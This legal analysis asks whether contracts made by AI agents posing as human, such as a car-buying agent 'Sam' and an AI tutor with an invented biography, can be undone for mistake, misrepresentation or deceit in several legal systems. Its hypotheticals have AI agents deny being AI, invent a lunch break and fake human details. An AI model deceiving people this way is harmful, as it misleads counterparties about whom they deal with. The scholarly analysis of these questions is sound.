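Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. The majority therefore looked to the programmer, Boonen, because B2C2's software was deterministic. It always produced the same output from the same input, so its actions could be traced to his choices. The majority considered his knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the contracts were formed, so the test would also cover someone who learned of a mistake after writing a program and let it run to exploit the mistake. The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that, even if he had not foreseen the particular mistake.

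B2C2 won. Boonen had chosen the fallback price mainly to protect his company if something unexpected happened, and he had not foreseen the chain of failures. The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term. This put them in the same position as the party that miscounted the days in *Statoil*.

This approach treats the dealership as knowing of the seller's mistake if it designed the deception. A manager who writes "use the name Sam and mention breaks" knows that sellers will take Sam for a human, even if he never hears of this particular seller. A manager who avoids reading the conversations because he suspects what they contain also counts as knowing, since the judges treat deliberate blindness as actual knowledge. The private man who told his phone to find him a hatchback probably knew nothing. That would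 not matter much in the car sale, which is valid either way under *Smith v Hughes*, but it could decide a tutoring case or a case in which the seller had made bargaining with a human a condition.

This gap is odd because a deployer could end up knowing less, and owing less, by replacing an employee with Sam. If an employee had read the message about a real person, a court would normally treat the employee's knowledge as the deployer's. Software has no knowledge that the law can attribute to the deployer, at least if it is an instrument and not an agent in the legal sense. Low and Mik, who criticised the trial judgment in *Quoine*, warned that strictly requiring knowledge at the moment of contracting would exempt automated traders from the doctrine altogether, which they thought could not be correct. Holder and McDonald likewise point out that with autonomous systems a court has to attribute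 knowledge to somebody because it will not find knowledge of the ordinary kind.

Tan (2022) argues in *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* that *Quoine* does not deal adequately with systems that go on learning after release. Their programmers cannot predict or fully explain what they do, so actual knowledge will be hard to prove. He expects the equitable rule to become much more important, and considers widening both what counts as reason to know and what counts as unconscionable conduct. His definition of a non-deterministic system does not quite fit Sam. It excludes neural networks that stop learning once released, because he assumes they will always give the same answer to the same input, and many current agents run on models of that kind. These agents still vary their wording from one run to the next, and no programmer anticipated the seller's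 message. The important question is whether any human could have foreseen the exchange, and a network that has stopped learning may be just as hard to predict.

Jonathan Mance, who dissented in *Quoine*, would instead have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have understood on learning what had actually happened. The answer was easy here, because B2C2 sent an email about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" as soon as someone looked at the trades the next morning. Computers, he wrote, are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have made the contracts voidable, partly to protect later innocent buyers.

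Mance's test suits text conversations well, because a judge can read the surviving messages and decide what an honest buyer would have understood from "a real person for once". It would also prevent a party from gaining an advantage by not reading the messages. The majority objected that it was artificial to imagine a human taking a last look when both sides had chosen to trade by algorithm and had not bargained for a chance to review the result. That objection is sound for two professional traders but weak when applied to a woman who didn't know she was dealing with software. Still, Mance was concerned with errors so basic that anyone would see at once that the deal had gone wrong, and a fair price for a used car would not reveal such an error, whoever negotiated it.

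The majority preferred small adjustments to existing law and left any fundamental redesign to legislators.

In Australia, a successful claim makes the contract voidable, whereas an English court applying *Smith v Hughes* would find no contract. In *Taylor v Johnson* (1983), a landowner agreed to sell about ten acres for $15,000, believing the price was $15,000 an acre. The High Court of Australia let her rescind because the buyer knew of circumstances suggesting that she was seriously mistaken about a fundamental term and deliberately kept her from discovering the mistake. If the car seller had made human bargaining a fundamental term and the dealership had already resold the car, she might recover it from the new owner in England but not in Australia. In version one, with no such term, she would probably fail in both countries.

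### The American test

American courts are more flexible. Many follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that has no force of its own until a court adopts it. Under section 153, a person can cancel a contract for her own unilateral mistake if four conditions hold:

1. She was mistaken about a basic assumption on which she made the contract.
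2. The mistake has a material effect on the agreed exchange, to her disadvantage.
3. She does not bear the risk of the mistake under section 154.
4. Enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or the other party had reason to know of the mistake or was at fault in causing it.

The mistake need not concern a term, the requirement that defeats her in England, and the other party need not know of it. In the California Supreme Court's *Donovan v. RRL Corp* (2001), a newspaper's error led a dealership to advertise a used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. The customer who accepted did not know the price was wrong. The court still released the dealership from the contract, because it had acted in good faith and enforcement would have cost it more than $9,000 of its original investment while giving the customer a $12,000 windfall.

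The seller has a reasonable case on the first condition. An assumption can be basic even if nobody consciously considered it. The Restatement's official comments give the example of an annuity on another person's life, where both sides take for granted that the person is alive. In 2015 a court might easily have accepted that someone haggling by text takes for granted that the other party is human, but this becomes harder to argue as agents become common.

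She will probably fail the second condition. She accepted $600 less than her asking price, a drop of 7.5 per cent. The California Supreme Court listed cases in which errors of 6 or 7 per cent were enough, but those were errors in the price itself. California judges distinguish such errors from errors of judgment, because a person who misjudges a deal still gets the agreement she meant to make, and the seller meant to take $7,400. She would therefore have to show that Sam's stamina or its knowledge of thousands of other sales pushed the price below what a human buyer would have paid. Even then, the shortfall might be too small to make the exchange unfair.

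Under section 154 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, a party bears the risk of a mistake if the contract gives it to her, if she knew that she had only limited knowledge and treated it as sufficient, or if a court finds it reasonable to place the risk on her. A seller who wondered whether Sam was a bot and carried on without asking could fail on the second ground. If she never suspected anything, a court could reasonably leave the risk with the dealership, which could have corrected her mistake in one line. Under section 157, her carelessness in not asking would not bar her claim unless it amounted to bad faith or unfair dealing.

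The seller can meet the fourth condition more easily in versions two and three, because Sam's story about lunch or Sam's denial caused her mistake. A private deployer who expected neither message could still dispute that he was at fault. If Sam merely stayed silent, a dealership that runs thousands of such conversations still has reason to know what sellers assume. A private deployer may not have reason to know this, and the seller would then have to argue that a fair price is unconscionable.

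The parent who paid $90 an hour for Anna is much more likely to meet the condition that the car seller fails, because her mistake altered the exchange itself. She expected an hour of a teacher's time and got software that may cost the company a few cents to run. The company invented a biography for Anna, so it can hardly deny that it had reason to know what the parent believed.

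## False statements, silence and undisclosed principals

The law of mistake gives the car seller little help because she never expressed her belief that Sam was human. She has a stronger case if Sam led her to believe it, because the victim of a misrepresentation doesn't have to show that a human negotiator was part of the bargain or that the price was unfair.

### What the seller has to prove

In England, she can rescind if the deployer, or Sam on his behalf, made a false statement of fact that induced her to sell. She can do so even if nobody was dishonest, because dishonesty matters mainly for damages. Under *Derry v Peek* (1889), a statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or doesn't care whether it is true. The victim of a fraud can recover all the loss it directly caused. The Misrepresentation Act 1967 adds damages for careless statements, which the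 speaker must pay unless he proves that he believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to. If there was no fraud, a court may award damages instead of rescission.

American law reaches a similar result under a different rule. Under section 164 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a person can cancel a contract if a fraudulent or material misrepresentation induced her to agree and she had good reason to rely on it. A misrepresentation is material if it would probably lead a reasonable person to agree, or if the speaker knows it would probably lead this particular person to agree. She can therefore cancel because of an honest misstatement if it is material, or because of a deliberate lie even about something most people would ignore.

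Damages for fraud are harder to get. The Massachusetts jury instructions, *Misrepresentation* (2021), require proof that a reasonable person would have thought the fact important, that the false statement was one of the main reasons for the victim's decision, and that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The victim must also have lost money, and a seller who got a fair price probably hasn't. Victims cannot claim for distress.

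### A name, a lunch break and a denial

A first name is probably not a misrepresentation. The deployer does call the software Sam, and under the Massachusetts instructions the test is what a reasonable person would take the words or conduct to mean, so the seller's own inference that Sam was human is not enough. A full name, a job title and a photograph of a person would be much closer to a statement that a person is writing.

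English courts accept that conduct can amount to a statement. In *Spice Girls v Aprilia* (2002), all five members of the band posed for a scooter company's promotional pictures although they knew that one of them planned to leave. The Court of Appeal held that by taking part they had represented that they knew of no such plan. An AI agent that used a photograph of a person or invented typing errors could similarly be representing that it is human, especially if it used both.

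The mention of a lunch break in version two is a false statement of fact, but it gave the seller no reason to sell the car. She would have to base her case on the message's implication that a human wrote it, and show that this influenced her. That is possible but not easy if she never raised the subject.

Version three is the clearest case. Sam's denial is false and specific, and the seller's question is evidence that the answer mattered to her. She doesn't have to prove that it was her only reason for selling. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), an investor won even though he had lent money to a company partly because its directors lied about how they would use it and partly because he had misunderstood his security for the loan. English judges readily infer that a fraudulent statement had some effect, and in *Zurich v Hayward* (2016) the Supreme Court let an insurer undo a settlement even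 though it had suspected the injured man of exaggerating. A seller who half suspected Sam could therefore still rescind.

If there was no fraud, she generally has to show that she would not have made the same contract without the false statement. The deployer will reply that she advertised the car for $8,000 because she wanted money, and would have taken $7,400 from anyone. Field evidence that customers buy less after learning a bot is selling to them would help her, but it concerns buyers and cannot prove what she would have done.

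The private man who never expected his assistant to deny being an AI has committed no fraud, but he may still owe damages under the 1967 Act. If Sam's words count as his own, his defence is that he reasonably believed them, and he can't have believed that the assistant on his phone was human. A court might resist this result, since Parliament wrote the section with careless speakers in mind, not people who didn't know that a statement was being made on their behalf. Even so, his ignorance would not prevent rescission in England, or in America if the denial was material. This gives the seller a real advantage over pleading mistake, which under *Quoine* would require her to find a human who knew of her error.

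The most important bar to rescission here is resale to an innocent buyer, because a dealership that resells cars within days will often defeat her claim through its ordinary business. A court will also refuse rescission if the two sides can no longer give back roughly what they received.

### When silence counts as a statement

In version one Sam writes nothing about what it is, and common-law courts rarely treat silence as a false statement. *Culpable Silence* (1998), an article on liability for non-disclosure, quotes the French scholar Muriel Fabre-Magnan's remark that English law has been "traditionally hostile to the imposition of duties of disclosure". Under the Massachusetts jury instructions, a party similarly has no duty to volunteer information unless someone asks, which is close to a legal rule of disclosure on request.

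Anyone who does speak about a subject must not leave out facts that change the meaning of what they say. In the Massachusetts example, a person who tells a house buyer that the septic system works must add that it is about to fail, if he knows this. Suppose the dealership's first message reads, "We use some automated tools, but Sam will look after your sale." Both halves could be true, but most readers would still conclude that Sam is not one of the automated tools.

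A true statement can also become false before the contract is made. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor selling his practice truthfully told the buyers that it earned £2,000 a year. He then fell ill, and by the time they signed, takings were down to about £5 a week. He should have corrected the figure, and the buyers could rescind. The same thing can easily happen in customer service when a human employee confirms that she is a person, then hands over to an AI agent halfway through the conversation. If the customer then signs a contract because he thinks he is still talking to her, her statement has become a misrepresentation.

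Section 161 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* collects the American rules. Silence about a known fact counts as a statement that the fact does not exist in only four cases:

1. The silent party knows that disclosure would stop an earlier statement from misleading.
2. He knows that disclosure would correct the other side's mistake about a basic assumption of the contract, and his silence falls short of good faith and reasonable standards of fair dealing.
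3. He knows that disclosure would correct the other side's mistake about what a document says or does.
4. The other side has a right to know because the two have a relationship of trust and confidence.

Trust will seldom matter between strangers haggling over a car, but it could matter a good deal when an AI agent answers a client in the name of her lawyer or financial adviser, who already has to tell her things that affect her interests.

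The rule about basic assumptions is the seller's best chance in version one. The speaker in a lecture on the section, transcribed by Amara, explains that the rule can apply even when the silent party is not responsible for the other's confusion. The seller also doesn't have to show that her error made the exchange unfair, which is the condition she failed under the American test for mistake. But the deployer must actually know that disclosure would correct her mistake, and even a dealership could dispute that it knew what this particular seller assumed.

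Whether silence breaches fair dealing is harder to predict. Verkerke (2014), in *Contract Doctrine Theory Practice*, a casebook for American students, pairs two cases about sellers who didn't disclose a house's history. In *Reed v King* (1983), a California buyer learned from a neighbour that a woman and four children had been murdered in her new home ten years earlier. The appeal court worried that buyers would try to escape contracts over trivial or irrational dislikes, but it let her claim go ahead because she alleged that the murders had lowered the market value. In *Stambovsky v Ackley* (1991), the owner of a house in New York State had told a national magazine and the local press that it was haunted, but hadn't told the buyer, who was from New York City. The judges voted three to two to let him try to cancel the contract, but they refused him damages.

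*Reed* weakens the car seller's case, since a car is worth the same whoever bargained for it. *Stambovsky* helps her more, because the homeowner had herself created the house's reputation for being haunted, and an outsider was unlikely to discover it. A dealership that builds a convincing Sam has likewise created the problem it doesn't disclose. But *Stambovsky* is a single divided decision, which makes it weak support, and defence lawyers will point out that the reputation also affected the house's value.

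### Why people may hide whom they act for

For well over two centuries, common-law courts have allowed people to bargain through a go-between who doesn't reveal that he is acting for someone else. For example, a developer who wants six adjoining plots might send someone else to buy them, because the owners would raise their prices if they knew. Lawyers call the developer an undisclosed principal. According to *The Undisclosed Principal Doctrine* (Dempster, 2022), the go-between must have the principal's actual authority and intend to act for him. The principal can then enforce the contract, and the other side, once it discovers him, can sue either him or the go-between.

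This is odd, since nobody can agree to deal with a person they have never heard of. Dempster rejects four explanations, including the theory that each side silently consents to deal with whoever may be behind the other, and concludes that the doctrine is an exception that probably came from the customs of merchants. Lord Sumption wrote in a 2018 case that it survives "on account of its antiquity rather than its coherence". The usual justification is practical. LawTeacher's *Theoretical Justification* (2018) quotes Lord Lloyd's view, in a 1994 Privy Council appeal, that commercial convenience is enough. *The Undisclosed Principle of Undisclosed Principals* (1975), a comment in a Canadian law journal, makes the case that the principal controls the go-between and takes the benefit, so making him answerable does little harm, and once he is answerable it seems fair to let him enforce the deal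 as well.

*Sec 976 Rights Of Principal On Contract*, part of an old American treatise reproduced by Chest of Books, says the other side cannot treat this silence about the principal as fraud. That helps deployers in version one. If a buyer may conceal that someone else will own the car, it is hard to see why he must reveal that the go-between is software.

### The limits

Courts make an exception if the other side cares who the principal is. In *Said v Butt* (1920), which Legal Guide's *Principal & Third Party* summarises, a theatre had twice refused to sell Said a ticket after a dispute with him. He sent a friend to buy one without saying whom it was for, and the theatre turned Said away. The judge held that Said had no contract with the theatre. It was the first night of a play, when a theatre chooses its audience with some care, so the personal element was too strong for an undisclosed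 principal to claim the contract.

*Dyster v Randall* (1926) reached the opposite result. Dyster knew that Randall would never sell him a certain piece of land, so he had someone else negotiate for it. Randall found out and refused to complete the sale. The court enforced the contract because a sale of land is not personal in the way that the sale of a first-night ticket is. A seller's private dislike of the buyer does not make an ordinary sale personal, even if the buyer knows about the dislike.

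*Said v Butt* fits a used-car sale poorly because the buyer's identity usually matters little, as in a sale of land. It fits better when a dog breeder questions would-be owners at length before she lets a puppy go. If an AI agent charms her on behalf of a man she would have rejected, she has not assessed the actual buyer, even though she asked the questions to judge his character.

The result also changes if the go-between lies. In *Archer v Stone* (1898), a landowner asked the buyer whether he was acting for a particular man. The buyer falsely said no, and the court refused to enforce the sale. The American rule, in section 6.11(4) of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, lets the other side cancel the contract if the go-between falsely says that he is not acting for anyone, and he or his principal had notice that the other side would not have dealt with the principal. *Ratification and Undisclosed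 Principals* (Rochvarg, 1989) lists few exceptions to a hidden principal's right to enforce a contract, and one is for contracts that the other side would have refused. Section 6.11(4) expressly requires a lie.

Section 6.11(4) protects people who object to the principal. The seller would have been glad to deal with the dealership or the private man, and objects only to the go-between. The subsection therefore doesn't cover an AI agent that writes to her, "I'm buying it for myself," even though the statement is false because Sam is acting for someone. A court could extend the rule by analogy, and the natural extension would require both a false denial of being an AI and notice that the seller refuses to bargain with one. Her question in version three shows that she cares, but not quite that she would have walked away. Saying "I don't deal with bots" would show both.

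She may not need the analogy, because ordinary misrepresentation already covers the denial and doesn't require notice that she would have refused. It also shouldn't matter whether the deployer or the software composed the lie. The 1975 comment describes *Garnac Grain v Faure*, in which a supplier had allegedly misled a trader while acting as another company's hidden principal. The supplier turned out not to be the principal, but the trial judge, and more tentatively Lord Justice Diplock, thought that a hidden principal's fraud should let the other side rescind. The comment argues for a broader rule under which even an innocent false statement by either the principal or the go-between undoes the bargain.

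Unlike a human go-between, Sam can't be sued. Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) explains that a go-between who hides his principal is normally liable on the contract himself, because the other side thought it was dealing with him. If the principal never appears, the other side can still sue the go-between. But a seller who delivers a car on credit to "Sam" and can't find the deployer has no one to pursue, so she needs to know who the deployer is more than Randall needed to know about Dyster.

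That gap does not protect a deployer she can identify. In *Danziger v Thompson* (1944), according to the 1975 comment's reading of a confusing report, a landlord recovered rent from a parent although the daughter who signed the lease was too young to be sued. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires an agent to agree to act for the principal, which software, unlike the daughter, cannot do.

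The other weakness is factual. Lord Justice Diplock reasoned in a 1968 case that in ordinary commerce a go-between may assume the other side is willing to deal with anyone, unless the other side shows that it isn't or the circumstances should make that clear. Traders in tractors or grain probably don't mind who is behind an offer, but it is much less certain that private sellers don't mind whether a person is writing to them. The old cases contain no evidence on this.

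### Agency law for AI agents

Computer scientists have mostly thought about two parties, the user and the software. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) also consider third parties, who may not know for whom an AI agent acts. They call this the disclosure problem. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but Riedl and Desai point out that developers do not yet treat such disclosure as part of honesty. In theory, honesty should make an agent truthful about being an AI and about its principal. This omission makes little difference in an ordinary chat, because the user knows what the model is and usually no outsider is involved.

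They expect existing payment systems to solve much of the problem. An online shop already requires a card or an account, so it learns who will pay even if software places the order. The problem remains in deals where the bargaining happens before any such check, or where there is no check at all. Their example is a bot that books restaurant tables and resells them, leaving the restaurant with an empty table and nobody to charge if the diners don't arrive. The car sale has the same problem, since Sam and the seller settle everything by text before any payment is made.

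Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to disclose, and warn that courts may otherwise hold developers liable. They don't say whether an agent should volunteer the information or wait for a question, or what happens to a contract made without it. They also want agents to be loyal to their users unless loyalty would break the law. These aims conflict more than Riedl and Desai acknowledge. Dyster broke no law by hiding his identity, and a loyal agent would have kept his secret. A human go-between has a reason to reveal his principal, because he is personally liable if he doesn't. Software has no such liability, so someone would have to write the duty into its training or into a statute.

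Desai and Riedl's longer article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), is cautious about borrowing the old rules directly. It treats agency law as a list of harms to avoid and looks for engineering solutions, on the ground that penalties designed for people do not discipline software. This approach is sensible for a developer but gives little guidance to a judge who has to decide whether the woman gets her car back.

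### Consumer-protection law

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a dealership without waiting for the seller to sue. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it involves a representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The Commission doesn't need to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone lost money. It presumes that express claims are material, so a scripted denial would be easy to challenge. An invented lunch break, or a biography for an AI tutor, could count as an implied claim to be human.

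The case against silence is weaker here too. In *International Harvester* (1984), the Commission separated half-truths, which can deceive, from pure omissions, where a company says nothing that would give a false impression. The Commission will not normally call a pure omission deceptive, though it may find the omission unfair if it causes substantial injury. The result in version one would depend on whether a text message that reads as if a person wrote it already gives a false impression. Wilkinson Ryan (2025), writing about American consumer contracts, argues that questions about what misleads people are deeply empirical, and this is one of them. The answer may differ between a message from a national chain and one from an apparent neighbour.

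The Commission also protects people who sell to companies. In 2022 the home-buying firm Opendoor agreed to pay $62 million to settle charges that it had misled homeowners about how much they would make by selling to it. Consumers cannot sue under the federal Act. The usual remedy is an order to stop the conduct, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v FTC* (2021) the Commission has found it harder to recover money for victims. Most states have similar statutes that let consumers sue, but many of them cover only people who buy or lease, so they would not protect a woman selling her car.

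In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 expressly covers a consumer who sells something to a trader. It prohibits misleading omissions, where a trader leaves out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision and the omission is likely to change that decision. The Act doesn't list the use of AI among the facts that a trader must always give, so a regulator would have to show that it mattered to the decision. A false denial is easier to challenge, as a misleading action. The Act also bans a trader from posing as a consumer, whatever the effect on anyone's decision. If Sam let the seller think that a neighbour wanted the car for himself, the dealership could have broken that ban by hiding that it was a dealership, even if the seller didn't care that Sam was software.

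The Competition and Markets Authority can enforce these rules itself, order a firm to compensate consumers and fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The seller's rights are narrower. Regulations from 2008, which the government kept in force when the new rules began in April 2025, let a consumer end a contract if a misleading action was a significant factor in her decision, but they do not cover misleading omissions. In version three she could use them to try to get her car back from the dealership, but in version one she could only complain to the regulator.

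## Mistake and deceit in civil-law countries and international model rules

In civil-law countries, where private law rests on a written code, the seller would also plead mistake or deceit. According to Max-EuP 2012, an encyclopedia of European private law, civil lawyers have sorted mistakes by subject since the Middle Ages, including mistakes about the identity of the other party. The modern German and French codes also cover mistakes about that party's qualities. This helps her more than English law would, because in England a mistake about an attribute cannot make a contract void. But she has to show that the quality mattered to this kind of deal, which is hard in a car sale.

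She has a better chance with deceit, but it requires intent. The private buyer did not know that his assistant had denied being an AI, so a German or French court probably would not undo his purchase. An English court could undo it because of the innocent false statement.

### Germany

Section 119(2) of the German Civil Code lets a party cancel a contract because of a mistake about certain characteristics of a person or thing. The University of Texas School of Law's *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, an English translation of the code, describes these as characteristics "regarded as significant in human affairs". LawEuro's *Title 1. Capacity to contract* uses the phrase "customarily regarded as essential", which makes it clearer that general practice sets the standard. The mistaken party must also show that she would not have agreed if she had known the facts and considered the matter sensibly.

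Whether a characteristic is essential depends on the transaction. A buyer's ability to pay matters in a sale on credit but hardly at all in a sale for cash. The seller got her money, so it is hard to see why the texter's nature would be essential. Another problem for her is that she contracted with the deployer, who is the human or company she supposed him to be. German lawyers sometimes take account of a third person's characteristics, but only if the deal depends on that person.

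The parent who hired Anna, the AI tutor with an invented biography, could argue much more convincingly that being human is essential to teaching. But she may not need that argument, because section 613 requires someone who owes a service to perform it in person unless the contract indicates otherwise. A freelance tutor who quietly hands the lessons to software has therefore probably broken the contract.

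If a court did accept the car seller's mistake, she could cancel by notifying the deployer without culpable delay after learning the truth. The contract would then count as void from the start, and section 122 might require her to compensate the deployer for losses from relying on it. Suppose the private man had turned down another hatchback that was underpriced by $700, and the seller's car was worth $500 more than he paid. He lost $700 by relying on the contract, but section 122 limits his compensation to the $500 he would have gained from the deal.

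She owes the deployer no compensation if it knew or should have known of her mistake. A dealership that made Sam seem human, with a human name and a lunch break, could therefore expect none. In England, the other side's knowledge helps decide whether a mistaken party has any remedy, while under section 119(2) it mostly decides who bears the cost.

Section 123 covers deceit, which MTR Legal's *Error Concerning Qualities (Deception)*, an entry in a law firm's lexicon, lists as a separate ground from section 119(2). Section 123 is more favorable to the seller because the lie need not concern an essential characteristic, she need not have lost money, and she owes no compensation. She has a year from discovering the deceit to cancel. If the dealership told Sam to deny being an AI, and the denial contributed to her decision to sell, she should win.

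German labour courts allow a job applicant to answer falsely if an employer asks something it has no right to ask, such as whether she is pregnant. A deployer would have a weaker claim to a similar freedom, because the applicant's lie protects her from discrimination, while the dealership's lie protects only its bargaining position.

The private man did not deliberately deceive anyone. If software has no intentions, Sam cannot have done so on his behalf either. The company that built Sam might have, if it designed it to pass as human, but under section 123(2) a third party's deceit counts against the man only if he knew or should have known of it. The seller could still accuse him of carelessness before the contract was made. German courts sometimes undo a contract on that basis, as a form of damages, but they require a financial loss, and she has none if the price was fair.

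If the dealership in version two scripted the lunch break, it meant sellers to think Sam was human, so intent is easy to prove. As in England, it is harder to show that the message influenced the seller.

Silence is deceit only if there was a duty to speak, and normally each side has to ask about whatever matters to it. The Federal Court of Justice made an exception in 2010 for a shop lease in Magdeburg. The tenant had not told the landlord that it would sell almost exclusively a clothing brand that the public associated with the far right. The court held that the tenant should have volunteered this unusual fact, because the landlord could not expect it and it was obviously very important to him. The landlord could therefore cancel the lease.

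That decision helps the car seller less than it first appears. The shop threatened the building's reputation for years, while Sam's involvement ended with the sale. AI agents are also becoming more common, which makes it harder to argue that she could not have expected one. The exception fits the tutoring company better, because the company knows that parents choose a teacher partly for personal qualities and that Anna's biography stops them from asking.

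Even if the original seller's claim succeeds, they may not get the car back. German law lets a good-faith buyer become the owner of goods that the previous owner handed over voluntarily, so if the car has been resold, the original seller is usually left with a claim for money.

### France

The French Civil Code, whose rules on these points were rewritten in 2016, is stricter about mistakes concerning people. Article 1132 allows a party to annul a contract for an excusable error about the essential qualities of the other party, or of what that party must perform. Article 1134 allows annulment for errors about the other party only in contracts made with regard to the person. That includes choosing an arbitrator or a business partner, but not selling a used car to whoever offers enough money.

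The dog breeder who questions would-be owners before selling a puppy might qualify, because she chooses the buyer as well as the price. But her relevant mistake would be about the buyer's character, not about the software that persuaded her.

Anna's pupil can rely on article 1133, which defines the essential qualities of a performance as those the parties expressly or tacitly agreed on and took into account when contracting. A biography and a price of $90 an hour are good evidence that the parties tacitly agreed a human would teach.

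In French law, the car seller's wish to bargain with a person is a motive. Under article 1135, an error about a motive is a ground for annulling the contract only if the parties expressly made that motive a decisive element of their consent. Stating the wish in her advertisement would probably not meet this requirement, but a buyer's written confirmation that a person was bargaining might.

Deceit is broader than mistake. Article 1137 covers obtaining someone's consent through manoeuvres or lies, and deliberately hiding information one knows is decisive for the other party. Under article 1139, an error caused by deceit is always excusable, and it counts even if it concerns only a motive. The seller can therefore succeed on a preference most people would find odd, provided she would otherwise have refused to sell or sold on substantially different terms. In version three the dealership should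 lose. Version two fits "manoeuvre" well, but she would again have to prove that the lunch break made a difference.

The dealership can safely stay silent only while it doesn't know that the point is decisive for her. If her advertisement read "no bots" and a manager saw it and let Sam negotiate anyway, article 1137 seems to apply. She would then be better off than in England, where a court might treat the same words as a preference rather than a contract term.

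She could also invoke article 1112-1, the general duty to inform. A party who knows something decisive for the other's consent must reveal it if the other legitimately doesn't know it or trusts him to speak. However, the information must have a direct and necessary link with the content of the contract or the qualities of the parties. The nature of a go-between in a cash sale has no such link, but Anna's nature has an obvious link with the content of a tutoring contract. The company could not exclude the duty in its terms and conditions. Breach leads to damages, and to annulment only if the customer also proves mistake or deceit. Article 1137 does not mention a duty to inform, and French scholars disagree about whether silence can be deceit without one.

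Neither article requires a party to reveal its estimate of value. In the *Baldus* case of 2000, a woman had sold photographs by Édouard Baldus for 1,000 francs each to a buyer who knew they were worth far more. The Court of Cassation, the highest civil court, held that the buyer had no duty to tell her. Sam therefore need not disclose what it has learned about used hatchback prices from thousands of earlier sales, even though not knowing this probably cost the seller more than her mistake about Sam's nature.

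The private man is fairly safe from a claim of deceit in France too. Article 1138 extends deceit to lies by a party's representative or employee, but Sam is legally neither. If Sam is the man's instrument, the denial is the man's own statement, but deceit requires intent and he did not intend the denial.

### Japan and China

Article 95 of Japan's Civil Code, as amended from 2020, makes a declaration voidable for a mistake that is important in light of the deal's purpose and common sense in such transactions. If the mistake concerns a fact that a party took as the basis of the deal, that party must also have indicated that they were relying on it. The seller gave no such indication in version one. Her question in version three may count as an indication, but she would still have to show that having a human negotiator is important to a car sale.

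The Supreme Court of Japan applied the older wording of the mistake rule in a January 2016 case. A credit guarantee corporation had guaranteed a bank's loan to a company that turned out to have links with organised crime, and would have refused had it known. The court upheld the guarantee because both sides were professionals who could have foreseen the problem and written a term to cover it, but did not. On that reasoning, whether a texter is human is unlikely to count as part of the bargain, although a private seller has more excuse than a guarantee corporation for not drafting a term. A scripted denial of being an AI falls under article 96, on fraud, which does not require the fact to be a basis of the deal. The right to cancel for mistake or fraud cannot be used against a later buyer who acted in good faith and without negligence.

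Article 147 of China's Civil Code lets a party ask a court or arbitral tribunal to revoke a contract made under a serious misunderstanding. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 interpretation includes errors about the other party, as well as errors about things such as quality and price. An error qualifies if, on an ordinary understanding, the person would not have agreed without it. The seller would probably fail, for much the same reasons as in Germany. She also has only 90 days after learning of the error to apply.

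She has a year to claim fraud under article 148. The interpretation defines fraud as deliberately giving false information, or deliberately concealing the truth despite a duty to tell it, so that the other party makes a mistaken declaration. A dealership that planned Sam's denial deliberately gave false information. In version one, she would have to show that the dealership had a separate duty to disclose. Anna's pupil has a further advantage, because a business that defrauds a consumer in China owes the consumer three times the price of the service on top of the loss.

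### Do the model rules require an agent to identify itself?

The UNIDROIT Principles, the Draft Common Frame of Reference and the UNCITRAL Model Law do not require an AI agent to identify itself as one. In 2022 and again in 2023, the European Law Institute, a body of lawyers that proposes improvements to European law, recommended a duty to disclose, but it did not make a contract's validity depend on disclosure.

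The UNIDROIT Principles are a set of contract rules for international business, which parties can choose and arbitrators sometimes apply. They would not govern a woman's private car sale, but they could govern a fleet sale between two companies. Under article 3.2.2, a mistaken party can escape the contract only if a reasonable person in its position would have refused the deal or insisted on materially different terms had it known the truth. The other side must also either have shared or caused the mistake, have unfairly left the mistaken party in error when it knew or ought to have known of the mistake, or not yet have reasonably acted in reliance on the contract. According to the official commentary, mistakes about the other party's personal qualities normally don't count, except where, for example, a service requires particular qualifications. Fraud under article 3.2.5 includes failing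 to disclose what reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing require.

Scholars published the Draft Common Frame of Reference in 2009 as a possible basis for European contract law, and no legislature has adopted it. Its mistake rule suits the seller better because it depends on what she herself would have done and whether the other side could be expected to know it. For fraud by silence, it lists factors for deciding whether good faith required disclosure, including the cost of obtaining the information, whether the other party could reasonably get it elsewhere, and its apparent importance to her. The deployer of an AI agent already has the information, while the seller can get it only by asking. But its importance to her isn't apparent until she asks, so the factors favour her most when she does and Sam dodges the question.

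Both texts let a party avoid a contract for a mistake that the other side caused, even innocently. In the case of the private man, they are therefore closer to English law than to German or French law. However, the Draft also requires that he had reason to know she would have refused had she known the truth, which is hard to show if he never read her question.

Article II.–3:104 of the Draft also requires a business that starts a real-time conversation with a consumer, for instance by telephone or internet chat, to give its name and commercial purpose at the outset. If it does not, a consumer who enters into a contract as a result of the conversation can withdraw within a limited period. The dealership would have to disclose that it was a dealership, but not that software was writing its messages. The rule does not cover email, because neither side can interrupt the other, and it may not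 cover ordinary text messages for the same reason.

UNCITRAL left disclosure to other law and also left national rules on mistake in place. Under Article 5 of its Model Law, the seller cannot argue that the sale is invalid solely because no human reviewed Sam's acceptance, but she can still argue that she was mistaken or deceived, because that complaint would not rest on automation alone.

The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022) come closest to a general duty of upfront disclosure. Principle 4 requires disclosure that a decision is automated, unless this is obvious or unnecessary in the circumstances or the law makes an exception. A bank whose app screens loan applications automatically would have to tell applicants, but a shop with a complaints robot at its entrance would not have to tell customers, because they can see the robot.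 Sam's texts resemble the app. If the parties have had no earlier contact, the notice should come at the start of the interaction.

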